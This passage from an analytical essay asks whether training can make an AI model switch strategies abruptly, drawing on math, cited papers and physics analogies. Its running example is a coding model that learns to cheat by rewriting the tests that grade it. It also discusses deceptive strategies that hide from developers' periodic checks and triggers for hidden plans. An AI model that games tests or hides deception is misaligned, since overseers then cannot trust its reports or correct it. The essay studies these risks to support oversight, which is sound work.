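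Clipping still makes a large difference to PPO's results. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. The average without clipping was negative because of one task, where training ended up far worse than random behaviour. Each PPO update takes many gradient steps over several passes through the same data, so these results are evidence of harmful rapid transitions, not of one-step changes. With clipping, the first update on a simulated hopping robot moved the policy by about 0.02 nats.

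The ratio is also a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100, so PPO clips it, although very little probability has moved. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81 and stays inside the clipping range. If the second token opens a refusal, the model now starts its response some other way 20% of the time instead of 1%.

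### How far 0.01 nats can move a behaviour

By Pinsker's inequality, no event's probability can change by more than the square root of half the KL divergence. For a KL limit of 0.01 nats, this is √0.005, or 7.1 percentage points. If the limit applies to whole episodes, meaning everything the model does from receiving a task to finishing it, and the model cheats in 0.1% of them, Pinsker's inequality allows the cheating rate to rise to 7.2% in one step.

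We can do much better for rare behaviour. If we sort episodes into two groups, cheating and not cheating, the divergence between the old and new versions of this two-way split cannot exceed the divergence between the full distributions. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) uses in the same way for single tokens. With an old rate *p* and a new rate *q*, the condition becomes

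*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) ≤ 0.01

For *p* = 0.001, the largest *q* that satisfies this is about 0.0082. One step can therefore raise cheating from 0.1% to at most about 0.8%.

The next step starts from the new rate. If every step uses the whole allowance to increase cheating, the rate rises to 2.4%, 4.8%, 8.2% and 12.3%, and passes 50% on the twelfth step. This calculation puts the new model first in the divergence, as *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) does. With the old model first, as in the 2015 method, the first step can reach 1.35%, and the rate passes 50% on the eleventh step.

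A limit this strict rules out a one-step change from almost never cheating to usually cheating, at least on average over all episodes. It doesn't rule out a rapid transition, and developers who test every thousand steps could miss all twelve steps. This is a worst case, though, because every step would have to push the model towards cheating, with no part of any update going towards the other things it is learning.

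### Long responses use up the guarantee

Engineers often measure divergence per token, and a language model may write thousands of tokens in one episode. By the chain rule, these divergences add up over the response, so 0.001 nats per token over 10,000 tokens gives a total of 10 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in any probability to √5, or 224 percentage points, which rules nothing out because a probability can't change by more than 100 points. The two-way split doesn't rule out an abrupt switch either. Raising a behavior's probability from 0.1% to 100% takes ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, and 10 nats is enough to do the same for a behavior that used to occur once in 22,000 episodes.

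One way this could happen is through a change at a single decisive token. A coding model might begin either by fixing the program or by editing the tests, and everything else it writes follows from that choice. If all 6.9 nats fall on that token, the average over 10,000 tokens is only 0.0007 nats. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes stricter limits for early tokens because a shift there affects everything after it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives a related result from the first-order formula, that a change at one token counts in proportion to the probability that the model reaches that point.

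A separate limit on each token would catch a large change at the decisive token, but not a change spread thinly over the response. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten-million chance of starting to cheat at each token, or 0.1% over 10,000 tokens. A limit of 0.001 nats per token allows the chance at each token to rise to about 1.6 in 10,000. The model would then cheat in 79% of episodes after a single update that stayed within the limit at every token.

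To hold a 10,000-token response to 0.01 nats in total, engineers would need to keep the average at or below one millionth of a nat per token. Very tight limits can make training unworkable. In early runs of *FlashREINFORCE*, a rule that accepted responses only if their average token ratio was between 0.999 and 1.001 rejected up to 99% of the data, and training collapsed.

Li and colleagues found the same problem with guarantees about reward. These guarantees limit the error in the predicted improvement, not the change in behaviour, but they also weaken as responses get longer, for similar reasons. For a 4,096-token response with at most 0.0001 nats per token, the classical bound on the error is 1,677, although the reward can't exceed 1. Li and colleagues' tighter bounds cut this to 8.2, or 4.1 with more information about the change, which is still too loose to guarantee anything in this example.

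### Rare prompts

A limit on the average also allows large changes in unusual situations. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) shows that Pinsker's inequality still holds for averages, so limiting the average divergence also limits the average change in probabilities. But Li and colleagues prove that no limit on the average can control the maximum. Their proof uses one context where the divergence is 1 nat and sets it to zero everywhere else. As that context becomes rarer, the average approaches zero while the maximum stays at 1 nat.

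These limits still allow a dangerous change on a rare topic. If a topic comes up in one prompt in a thousand, an average limit of 0.01 nats lets the model change by 10 nats on that topic, provided it stays the same on every other. A harmful answer that it used to give once in 22,000 times could then become its only answer on that topic in a single step. The 0.8% limit would still hold, because the model would misbehave in only about 0.1% of all episodes.

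bayesian_kitten's worrying case, a jump from 0.9% to 51%, requires about 1.7 nats. A limit of 0.01 nats per episode forbids it as a general change in behaviour, but allows it in any kind of situation that makes up less than about one episode in 170. On inputs that never occur in training, such as the trigger for a hidden plan, the limit has no force at all.

### Adversarial examples

Gwern's objection from adversarial examples concerns changes to the input, whereas a training step changes the weights, but the same first-order arithmetic explains both. An image has many thousands of pixels. If an attacker changes each one slightly in the worst direction, the effects can add up to a large change in the output, just as the effects of a billion small weight changes can.

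A change to a network's weights can also exactly reproduce the effect of altering its input. Suppose that the first layer multiplies the input *x* by a matrix *W*, and that adding a small alteration δ to a picture of a cat makes the network classify it as a dog. The alteration changes the first layer's result by *W*δ. Adding *W*δ*x*ᵀ/‖*x*‖² to the matrix instead changes the result for the original picture by the same amount, so the network again classifies it as a dog. This change is no larger relative to the matrix than the alteration was relative to the picture, so if a 1% alteration to an input can flip the answer, a change of at most 1% to the first layer's matrix can flip it too.

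Adversarial examples show that a small weight change can have a large effect, but not how often real training updates do. An attacker searches for the direction that does the most damage to one answer, whereas a training step goes in the direction that lowers the loss on its batch. There is usually no reason for that to be the worst direction for some unrelated prompt. The nearly perfect predictions of Wang and colleagues suggest that updates with such large effects aren't common.

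Gwern also cited the "universal law of robustness", a theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke. Roughly, if a network closely fits noisy data, then with its weights fixed, its output must change steeply with its input somewhere, unless the network has about *d* times as many weights as the fit alone requires, where *d* is the number of input dimensions. The theorem implies nothing directly about how steeply the output changes with the weights, so a larger network that is smoother in its inputs could still be sensitive to a training step.

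### Choices between nearly equal options

Gwern's example of a discrete choice was a network that assigns a value of 0.5000001 to a friendly action and 0.4999999 to a catastrophic one. If the system always takes the action with the higher value, an update that moves each value by slightly more than one ten-millionth in the wrong direction makes it switch to the catastrophic action. If it instead picks each action with a probability equal to its value, the same update raises the chance of the catastrophic action only from 49.99999% to a little over 50%. This second system was already extremely dangerous before the update, and a few tests would have shown it.

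So the objection is correct for systems that take the top option, and these reversals are common in practice. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied two agents that learn Atari games by estimating a value for each action and usually taking the highest. Across 15 games, a single update changed the top action in about 9% of situations for one agent and 6% for the other. Each of the first agent's updates used 32 remembered moments of play. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the top action in 10% of situations, the median answer was 1,000.

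Near-ties between the best action and the runner-up were part of the cause, since a training method that widens the gap between them substantially reduced the changes. Deep networks also contributed, since the changes became much rarer when the researchers continued training with only a linear model. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) characterizes this effect as unexpected changes in situations outside the batch, as the overlap term in the first-order formula would suggest.

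But these constant reversals seldom produced a new strategy. Late in training on Pong, each update still switched the top action in about 5% of situations, yet the agent's score had stopped changing, so most of the switches must have made little difference to the result. A switch would matter if the agent valued two actions almost equally but one was catastrophic for people. The rates do not carry over directly to language models, because these agents had at most 5.5 million weights and language models normally sample from their probabilities. The planner that waits until deception is advantageous is a closer match to these agents, because it too takes whichever option it rates highest.

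### Networks trained to change in one step

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) deliberately produces networks that one step can transform. It looks for weights that will do well after one or a few further gradient steps on a new task, whereas ordinary training looks for weights that do well now. If *L* is the loss on that task, MAML minimises *L*(*w* − η∇*L*(*w*)), averaged over many tasks, instead of *L*(*w*).

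A network with two weights can show the effect. Suppose its output is *w*₁ × *w*₂ and it is trained on two tasks, with targets of 1 and −1. At *w*₁ = 0 the output is 0, halfway between the targets. With squared error and a learning rate of 0.01, one step changes *w*₁ by 0.02 × *w*₂ and leaves *w*₂ unchanged, so the output moves 0.02 × *w*₂² towards the target. If *w*₂ is 1, the output moves by only 0.02. If MAML has raised *w*₂ to 7.07, the same step changes *w*₁ by only 0.14 but moves the output to 1 or −1, depending on which task the example came from.

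The first-order formula is exact for this step and correctly predicts the large change. Behaviour can therefore change abruptly even where the network is smooth, because the slopes are steep. MAML proves that gradient descent can find such networks when the training objective favours them, though not that ordinary training finds them by accident. Entry B1 in *Evidence Sets* was therefore false as a universal claim.

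### Instability in real training runs

Training often runs close to the point where the first-order formula stops being reliable. Suppose the loss is a bowl, ½*aw*², where *a* measures how sharply it curves. One step with learning rate η multiplies *w* by 1 − η*a*. If η is 0.01 and *a* is 190, the factor is −0.9, so *w* jumps from side to side of the bowl while settling towards the bottom. If *a* is 210, the factor is −1.1, and every jump lands higher up. The threshold is *a* = 2/η, which is 200 here. At that point the first-order formula predicts a large fall in the loss, but the curvature cancels it completely.

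*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that the curvature in the sharpest direction rises during training until it reaches roughly the threshold of 2/η, and then stays near there. The loss goes up and down in the short term but falls in the long run. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), Zhu, Wang and colleagues built a simple function that behaves the same way and proved why its curvature ends up just below the threshold. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) analyzes this behavior with bifurcation theory, the study of how systems change in kind when a quantity crosses a threshold.

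This weakens any argument that treats each step as too small for curvature to matter. Along the sharpest direction, the usual estimate can be wrong by as much as the whole predicted change. But the instability also limits itself, and these results concern the loss, so they don't show that a model's strategy changes abruptly too.

When Google trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, in 2022, the loss jumped suddenly on about 20 occasions, even though the engineers capped the size of the gradient. They dealt with each spike by going back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps earlier and skipping a few hundred batches. The batches alone did not cause the spikes, because training on the same batches from a different checkpoint caused none. The effect of a batch can evidently depend a great deal on the state of the network. These spikes were easy to notice because performance got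 worse overall, whereas a change to a deceptive strategy might not raise the loss at all.

A finished model can also depend heavily on very few of its weights. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper, Mengxia Yu and colleagues set one weight to zero in a model with about seven billion. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose about a thousandfold, and its accuracy on standard tests fell to the level of guessing. Setting a weight to zero is usually a far larger change than a training step would make to it. The experiment shows that changing one weight among billions can break a model, but not that it can give a model a new aim while leaving it competent.

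## How smooth training rules produce sudden changes

A training run made entirely of small steps can still contain a sudden change. If learning part of something helps a network learn the rest faster, the network will make very little progress at first and then do nearly all of its learning in a small part of the run. This can happen even in a network with only one weight.

### A learner with two actions

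Suppose a coding model is trained on tasks that are too hard for it. Honest attempts earn a reward of 0, while rewriting the tests that grade its work earns a reward of 1. At the start, it rewrites the tests 0.1% of the time. A single weight θ sets this probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so θ starts at about −6.9.

Plain policy gradient moves θ in proportion to the slope of the expected reward. The expected reward here is simply *p*, and its slope with respect to θ is *p*(1 − *p*). With a learning rate of η, one step therefore raises θ by η*p*(1 − *p*). To find the effect on *p*, we multiply by the same slope again:

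Δ*p* ≈ η *p*²(1 − *p*)²

The slope affects how far each training step moves *p* in two ways. While *p* is small, the model rarely cheats, so it rarely receives the reward that would reinforce cheating. Any rise in θ also barely changes *p*, because the curve that converts θ into a probability is almost flat there. At *p* = 50%, each step moves *p* about 60,000 times as far as it did at the start.

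Adding up the steps gives the time the model takes to get from one probability to another. It is 1/η times the increase in

*F*(*p*) = 1/(1 − *p*) − 1/*p* + 2 ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

Going from 0.1% to 10% takes 999.5/η steps, and going from 10% to 90% takes only 26.6/η. On the way from 0.1% to 90%, the model therefore spends about 97% of its steps below 10%.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the full change takes about 10,260 steps. By step 5,000, about halfway through, the cheating rate has only doubled, to 0.2%. An engineer who saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would measure about 1% at step 9,000, 10% at step 10,000 and 99% at step 11,000. This late rise is rapid, but no single step adds more than 0.63 percentage points.

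The developers get some warning, since the model cheats at a low rate from the beginning. They could also forecast the transition, because while *p* is small, 1/*p* falls by roughly η at every step. It starts at 1,000 and reaches about 500 at step 5,000, so a straight line through those two points reaches zero at about step 10,000, which is close to when cheating rises sharply. But the forecast requires a lot of testing. In 10,000 test episodes, the model would cheat about 10 times at the start and 20 times at step 5,000, and chance alone could produce much of that difference. With 100,000 episodes, the doubling would be clear.

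The plateau also depends on the training rule. Natural policy gradient divides the slope of the reward by a measure of how strongly the model's probabilities respond to θ, called the Fisher information. In this example the Fisher information is *p*(1 − *p*), which cancels the slope exactly, so θ rises by η at every step and

Δ*p* ≈ η *p*(1 − *p*)

This is the logistic curve, which also describes the growth of a population with limited food. The model is now below 10% for about 52% of the run, and the climb from 10% to 90% takes almost all the rest. At the same learning rate, the whole run lasts only 91 steps, so the change takes fewer steps but is much less abrupt relative to the length of the run.

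### What the two-action learner leaves out

The formula follows the average update, but real updates are noisy. If the model attempts one task per step, it cheats about once in 1,000 steps at first. Each time it cheats, θ rises by about 0.1 and the cheating rate rises by about a tenth, at first from 0.1% to 0.11%. Neither changes in between. The start of the climb therefore depends partly on luck, and its standard deviation is about 2,300 steps, almost nine times the length of the climb. Larger batches reduce this spread. Noise can also prevent the learner from settling. *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems* (2020) suggests that if the learning rate is too high, the learner keeps wandering in a region around the best action instead of converging on it.

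The starting point matters even more when there are more actions. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three actions, where an inferior one started at 94%. When the best action started at 5% and the remaining one at 1%, the learner came close to the best policy within 100 iterations. When the best action started at 1% and the remaining one at 5%, the learner first moved towards an inferior action and took more than 7,000 iterations to escape. If all *K* actions start equally likely, the shortfall in reward after *t* iterations is at most 5*K*²/*t* at a suitable learning rate. For three actions, that is under 0.05 after 1,000 iterations.

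A learner may also never find the better action. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025), which studies learning from data that another policy collected, proves that the number of local maxima can grow exponentially with the number of actions. At a local maximum, every small change lowers the estimated reward, so gradient ascent stops there even if a much better policy exists. If an action starts with a probability of one in a billion, then by our formula the plateau lasts about ten billion steps. A run of 100,000 steps with one attempt per step would almost certainly never try that action.

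In a language model, though, the probability of cheating depends on weights that also serve many other tasks. Practice at something harmless, such as editing configuration files, could therefore raise the probability of editing the tests from one in a billion to one in a thousand before any cheating has earned a reward. The two-action learner can't represent this, so its plateau lengths shouldn't be taken as predictions for real models.

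### How a deep linear network learns one feature

Plateaus also occur in ordinary training on examples, not just in reinforcement learning. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found them in a deep linear network, which is simple enough to solve exactly. Such a network has several layers, each of which only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up. It can compute only what a single layer could, but it learns differently because its output depends on products of weights.

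If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the training data split into separate features, each linking a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs with some strength *s*. A network with two layers of weights and suitable starting weights learns each feature independently, and two numbers describe what it has learned about that feature. The first, *a*, is the strength of the path from the input pattern to the hidden layer, and the second, *b*, is the strength of the path from the hidden layer to the output pattern. Their product, *u* = *ab*, is the feature's strength in the network, and training minimises the squared difference between *u* and *s*.

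As in the toy formula for awareness and long-term goals, each number's slope is proportional to the other number, so if both start near zero, neither can grow quickly until the other has. Starting from *a* = *b*, Saxe and colleagues get

τ d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate and *t* counts training steps. The solution, from a starting strength *u*₀, is

*u*(*t*) = *s* e^(2*st*/τ) / (e^(2*st*/τ) − 1 + *s*/*u*₀)

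This is a logistic curve again. For a feature with *s* = 1, a starting strength of one millionth and a learning rate of 0.001, the network takes about 5,800 steps to learn the first 10% and about 2,200 more to reach 90%. A network with a single layer of weights follows τ d*u*/d*t* = *s* − *u* instead, so it learns fastest at the start and has no plateau.

The plateau lengthens only logarithmically as the starting weights shrink. If *u*₀ is a thousand times smaller, the network needs about 3,450 more steps. In the two-action learner, by contrast, a starting probability a thousand times smaller makes the plateau about a thousand times longer.

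The network also learns strong features before weak ones, because the time it takes to learn a feature is roughly proportional to 1/*s*. A second feature with *s* = 0.25 would reach 10% at about step 20,500, long after the network had finished learning the first. The loss falls by 94% when the network learns the strong feature, stays almost flat for more than 12,000 steps, and then falls again. Someone looking at the loss during this second plateau could easily conclude that training was over.

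More layers make the start slower and the climb steeper. With *D* layers of weights that all start equal, the equation becomes

τ d*u*/d*t* = *D* *u*^(2 − 2/*D*)(*s* − *u*)

As *D* grows, the exponent of *u* approaches 2, its value in the two-action learner. For a very deep network with *s* = 1 and *u*₀ = 0.001, reaching 10% takes about 99% as long as reaching 90%.

Saxe and colleagues compared their curves for the two-layer case with simulations of a linear network and a nonlinear one, both with small random starting weights, and found a reasonable match. They warned that the match with the nonlinear network probably depends on the problem, and that the solutions should not stay accurate once a network leaves its nearly linear early phase. They also found that the plateau is shorter, and the learning time hardly depends on depth, if every feature starts with a strength near 1. Certain orthogonal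 starting weights or a first round of training on unlabelled data can achieve this. Later training of a large language model starts from a network that already has strong connections for many things, so only skills and habits whose pathways are still weak should show a long plateau of this kind.

### From one saddle to the next

When *a* and *b* are both zero, both slopes are zero, so a network at exactly that point would never move, even though the loss would fall if both weights grew together. This is a saddle point, named for its resemblance to a mountain pass, which is level at the top but slopes down to either side. A network that starts near a saddle point moves away from it very slowly at first.

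Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how long networks with smooth nonlinearities take to escape the first plateau in training. They started the first *r* layers with weights of a small size ε and the other layers with weights of ordinary size. With one small layer, the escape time doesn't depend on ε. With two, it grows as log(1/ε), and with three or more it grows as 1/ε^(*r* − 2). Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore makes the escape time about 1.5 times as long with two small layers, 10 times as long with three and 100 times as long with four. These growth rates don't depend on the network's width or the number of ordinary layers.

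They checked this in simulations with one to six small layers. For each number of layers, they fitted one constant at the smallest value of ε and used it to predict the escape times at the other values. The predictions agreed closely with the simulations. The proof assumes infinitely small steps and a target that has some straight-line relationship with the inputs, and it covers only the first escape.

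Many networks then reach further saddles. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain why these exist. Any stationary point of a narrow network is also a stationary point of a wider one. For example, we can widen the network by adding a unit with all its weights at zero, or by splitting one unit into two identical copies that share its output. The copies receive identical gradients, so they stay identical, and the wide network keeps behaving like the narrow one. The best solution for a narrow network is therefore often a saddle for a wider one, which could do better by using another unit.

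Training can pass from one of these saddles to the next. The network stays for a while near a solution that effectively uses one unit, then moves fairly quickly to one that uses two and stays near it for a while. A unit may be a neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small pattern detector for images) or an attention head (the part of a language model that moves information between words).

Units come into use one at a time partly because small differences between them grow. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation d*v*/d*t* = *v*², where *v* is the size of a unit's weights. If one unit starts at 0.001 and another at 0.0009, the larger reaches 1 at time 999, when the smaller is still below 0.01. The researchers show that a similar process operates in simplified attention layers. In linear networks, the order comes from the data instead, as with the strong and weak features above.

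Zhang and colleagues confirmed some consequences of this in simulations. Adding heads shortened the plateaus in simplified attention, because the largest random starting values are closer together when there are more of them. Adding units to linear networks made little difference. Making all the features equally strong removed the later plateaus in linear networks but not in attention.

Larger random starting weights also shortened the plateaus, and with large enough ones the stages generally disappear. Networks with the tanh nonlinearity probably do not generally follow the pattern either. But when linear networks started from large weights that used only a few directions, the loss fell quickly at first and reached plateaus later. Rapid, smooth progress at the start of a run is therefore no evidence that the rest will be smooth.

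In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) study what happens inside a two-layer network during a plateau. Neurons with tiny weights are "dormant". They have almost no effect on the output, but they slowly turn towards directions that would reduce the remaining error. A dormant neuron becomes active, and the loss drops, when the running total of its usefulness, times the learning rate, reaches a threshold set by its starting size. In the simplest case the threshold is −ln(starting size), or 6.9 for a neuron that starts at 0.001.

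This running total is a progress measure, a quantity inside the network that changes steadily before behaviour does. That is encouraging for developers, because a process they could in principle track may be under way while the loss curve is flat. But calculating the total requires knowing which neurons are dormant and what error remains. It also relies on the neurons interacting only through that error, which they don't in large language models.

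Mathematicians have proved only parts of the saddle-to-saddle picture. Kunin and colleagues prove that their approximation becomes exact for one very simple kind of linear network as the starting weights shrink to zero, but they leave the general case open. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) analyses the first escape from a saddle in deep networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity, and cites experiments with several plateaus as motivation. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), proving the pattern for a whole training run is still an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

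In all of these theories, the weights move continuously. If we make the starting weights ever smaller and rescale time so the plateaus keep a fixed length, the path approaches a series of instantaneous jumps between saddles. But at any real starting size, each jump takes many steps, so the theories support rapid transitions, not one-step changes. They also describe gains in capability and don't predict which strategies a new unit will serve.

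### When more data favours a different solution

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, explains sudden changes in another way. It describes Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks, where many different settings of the weights compute the same function. A Bayesian learner gives every possible setting a probability and updates these probabilities as data arrive, instead of adjusting a single set of weights. After a certain amount of data, most of the probability may move from one kind of solution to a quite different kind.

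To compare two kinds of solution, we calculate a free energy for the region of weights around each. The region with the lower free energy has more probability. For *n* training examples, the free energy is roughly

*F* ≈ *n* × loss + λ ln *n*

The loss is the average error per example at the best point in the region. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how complex the solution is. It is low if many nearby settings of the weights work almost equally well, and high if the weights have to be exactly right.

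The logarithm comes from the volume of good weights. After *n* examples, only weights whose loss is within about 1/*n* of the best keep much probability. If the loss is *w*² for a single weight *w*, the width of that range shrinks as 1/√*n*, which adds ½ ln *n* to the free energy. If the loss is *w*⁴, the width shrinks only as *n*^(−¼), which adds ¼ ln *n*. In classical statistics every weight contributes ½ ln *n*, but in neural networks many weights contribute less. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a loss of *a*²*b*², which is zero whenever either weight is zero, so λ is ½ instead of the classical value of 1 for two weights.

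Now compare a simple solution with a more complex one that fits slightly better. If the simple solution has a loss 0.001 higher and a λ lower by 5, the learner prefers it as long as

0.001 × *n* < 5 ln *n*

The two solutions are equally likely at about 54,500 examples. At 50,000, the odds are about 60 to 1 in favour of the simple solution, and at 60,000 they are nearly 150 to 1 in favour of the complex one. The complex solution's share rises from 10% to 90% over about 4,800 examples. Its loss is only 0.001 lower than the simple solution's, so a chart of the loss might show almost no change while the learner switches from one to the other.

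The crossover point is only a rough estimate. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) notes that smaller terms in the free energy, including constants, can compete with the main ones. In this example, adding a constant 5 to the complex solution's free energy would move the crossover to about 60,000.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply this to alignment in *You Are What You Eat*. They worry that the intended behaviour may be complicated and that a much simpler shortcut may match it on most training examples. Training could then settle on the shortcut even if the intended behaviour fits the full data best. With enough data the learner would eventually switch to the intended behaviour, but training might stop before then.

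The switch could just as well go the other way. If honest work is the simple solution, and cheating is more complicated but earns a slightly better score, the same formula predicts honest behaviour early and cheating later. We should then expect a long record of good behaviour whether or not the system will later switch to cheating.

### Does gradient descent follow the same rule?

The obvious objection is that large networks aren't trained by Bayesian inference. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes that true Bayesian inference is computationally infeasible in practice and that engineers use local search methods such as SGD instead. A Bayesian learner can shift its probability between two regions however far apart they are, but SGD has a single set of weights that it must move in small steps, possibly through areas of higher loss. *Math for AI safety*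 calls it a central open question whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

Some replies are mathematical. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* studies gradient descent with added random noise and a small learning rate. It finds that the process drifts towards more degenerate regions, and that the pull becomes extremely strong close to them. This is roughly the preference for simplicity that the Bayesian theory predicts. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) relates the long-run behaviour of SGD to the Bayesian probabilities, adjusted for how accessible each region is. The adjustment seems sensible, but it means the objection is partly right, since a solution that SGD can't reach doesn't matter, however low its free energy.

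*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues verified the theory experimentally in 2023 for Bayesian learning in small models. For SGD, the paper describes the theory's connection to stages of learning in transformers, the networks behind modern language models, as conjectural.

The most direct transformer test cited by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues is by Carroll and colleagues (2025), who trained small transformers on linear regression problems. In each problem, the network had to work out a numerical rule from examples in its input. It could learn a general method or memorise the particular rules it met in training. Memorising had the higher estimated λ. The networks first approached the general method and then moved to memorising, just as a Bayesian learner would with more and more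 data. In grokking the order is reversed, with memorising first, so applying the theory requires estimating λ in each case rather than assuming that general solutions are the complex ones.

Elliott and colleagues extended the theory to reinforcement learning and tested it on an agent that learns to find cheese in a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the training episodes and in a random place in the rest. The agent went through three distinct strategies:

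- At first it moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was.
- It then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could.
- Finally it went straight to the cheese.

At each change of strategy, the agent's regret (its shortfall from the best possible reward) fell rapidly while the estimated λ rose just as sharply, a pattern called "opposing staircases". This is better evidence about strategies than a drop in the loss would be, because we can see that the agent behaved differently in each stage. A test that always put the cheese in the corner could easily miss the change from the second stage to the third, because the agent would behave much the same in both.

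Other explanations also fit these experiments. Saddle-to-saddle learning, which involves no Bayesian reasoning, predicts that a network will become more complex in stages as its errors fall. To tell the theories apart, researchers would need to use measured values of the loss and λ to predict when a switch will happen, then check that prediction in an ordinary training run. The opposing staircases are a weaker test because they match only the predicted direction of change.

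Free energy also doesn't determine how long a single network takes to switch. In the crossover above, a Bayesian learner takes 4,800 examples to shift its probability from one population of networks to another, and at the midpoint each population has half the probability. A developer has only one network, which might keep the old solution well after the crossover because there is no easy path away from it, and then switch at a speed that depends on the path it takes. Such a network may show none of the new behaviour until it starts to switch, whereas the two-action learner cheats at a measurable rate throughout its plateau.

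## Analogies from physics and biology

Singular learning theory borrows the concept of free energy from physics, and people on both sides of the dispute over gradual change have drawn many other comparisons from physics and biology. These comparisons are informative only if something in the original system corresponds to a training step. Without that, even a system famous for changing suddenly is a poor guide to whether a network could change in one step.

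### Avalanches

Gwern's first objection to entry B1 was that one snowflake can start an avalanche. The standard model of this is the sandpile that physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld described in 1987. A computer drops grains one at a time on random squares of a grid. A square that reaches four grains topples, passing one grain to each of its four neighbours, which may then topple too. Grains that cross the edge leave the pile.

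In a sandpile model on a three-by-three grid with two grains on each square, adding a grain to the centre causes no toppling. If every square holds three grains, the same addition topples the centre, then the squares beside it, then the corners. The pile settles after ten topplings, having lost 12 of its 28 grains. A large pile builds itself up to a state in which avalanches of every size occur, though small ones are far more common.

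In the sandpile analogy, each falling grain corresponds to a training step. Each avalanche finishes before the next grain falls, so the analogy supports the idea that a strategy could change in one step. But an avalanche spreads because toppling sand pushes neighbouring sand over a threshold, whereas a change in one weight during training does not trigger changes in its neighbours this way.

A network comes closest to a cascade when it runs, because a change in an early layer or at a decisive token can affect everything after it. The sandpile model is not evidence that real networks are close enough to a threshold for this to happen often. The model doesn't describe real sand very well either, since experiments with sand mostly failed to produce avalanches of every size. Experiments with long-grained rice came closer.

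### Magnets and phase transitions

Physicists describe a phase transition with an order parameter, a quantity that differs between the two states. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, give the example of water's density, which jumps at the boiling point.

The standard toy example is the Ising model of a magnet. Each square of a grid holds a spin that points up or down, and the energy is lower when neighbouring spins agree. Heat flips spins at random. The order parameter is the magnetisation *m*, the excess of one direction over the other as a share of all the spins. On an infinite grid with no outside magnetic field, its size is

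*m* = (1 − sinh(2/*T*)^(−4))^(1/8)

below a critical temperature of about 2.269, and zero above it. At *T* = 2.20 the formula gives 0.78, at 2.26 it gives 0.61, and by 2.27 the magnetisation has vanished. Physicists call this a continuous transition because *m* never jumps, but the curve becomes infinitely steep at the critical temperature. As with capability continuity, continuity alone does not limit how much a small change can do.

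The same model also has a first-order transition, in which the order parameter does jump. Below the critical temperature, a weak magnetic field pointing up gives a settled state with most spins up. If the field instead points down, even very weakly, the settled state has most spins down.

In training, the field could stand for something that changes steadily, such as the amount of data the network has seen. A single training step could then carry the field across zero. But the theory compares only settled states and doesn't describe how long the change between them takes. In a real magnet, regions of reversed spins have to form and grow, which takes many flips. The analogy therefore supports at most a rapid transition, not a switch in a single step.

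Strictly speaking, even the jump between settled states exists only in an infinitely large system. The probability of each arrangement depends on a smooth exponential of its energy, and a sum of finitely many smooth functions is smooth. For *N* spins at a temperature of 1, where almost all agree, the probability that they point up in a field *h* is roughly 1/(1 + e^(−2*Nh*)). This probability rises from 10% to 90% as the field increases by 2.2/*N*, which is 0.022 for 100 spins and about two millionths for a million.

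This rounding is presumably more noticeable when fewer parts of the network act together to produce the behaviour. A language model has billions of weights, but the number of parts involved could be far smaller, so the rounding could still be noticeable.

Arnold and colleagues looked for phase transitions in the Pythia language models, whose developers published checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. They compared the text that neighbouring checkpoints produced after very short prompts such as "I" or "?". The outputs changed greatly near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. Each time, only one checkpoint was unusual and the next had almost returned to the earlier behaviour, so Arnold and colleagues did not count these changes as phase transitions. Still, a developer who tested only the unusual checkpoint would have got a misleading picture of the run. The checkpoints are also too far apart to tell whether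 any of the changes happened in a single step.

### Supercooled water, spin glasses and chaos

Very pure water can stay liquid far below 0 °C and then freeze within seconds. Freezing has to start from a small crystal, and the surface of a crystal costs energy while its volume releases energy. For a round crystal of radius *r*, the net cost is

4π*r*²γ − (4/3)π*r*³*g*

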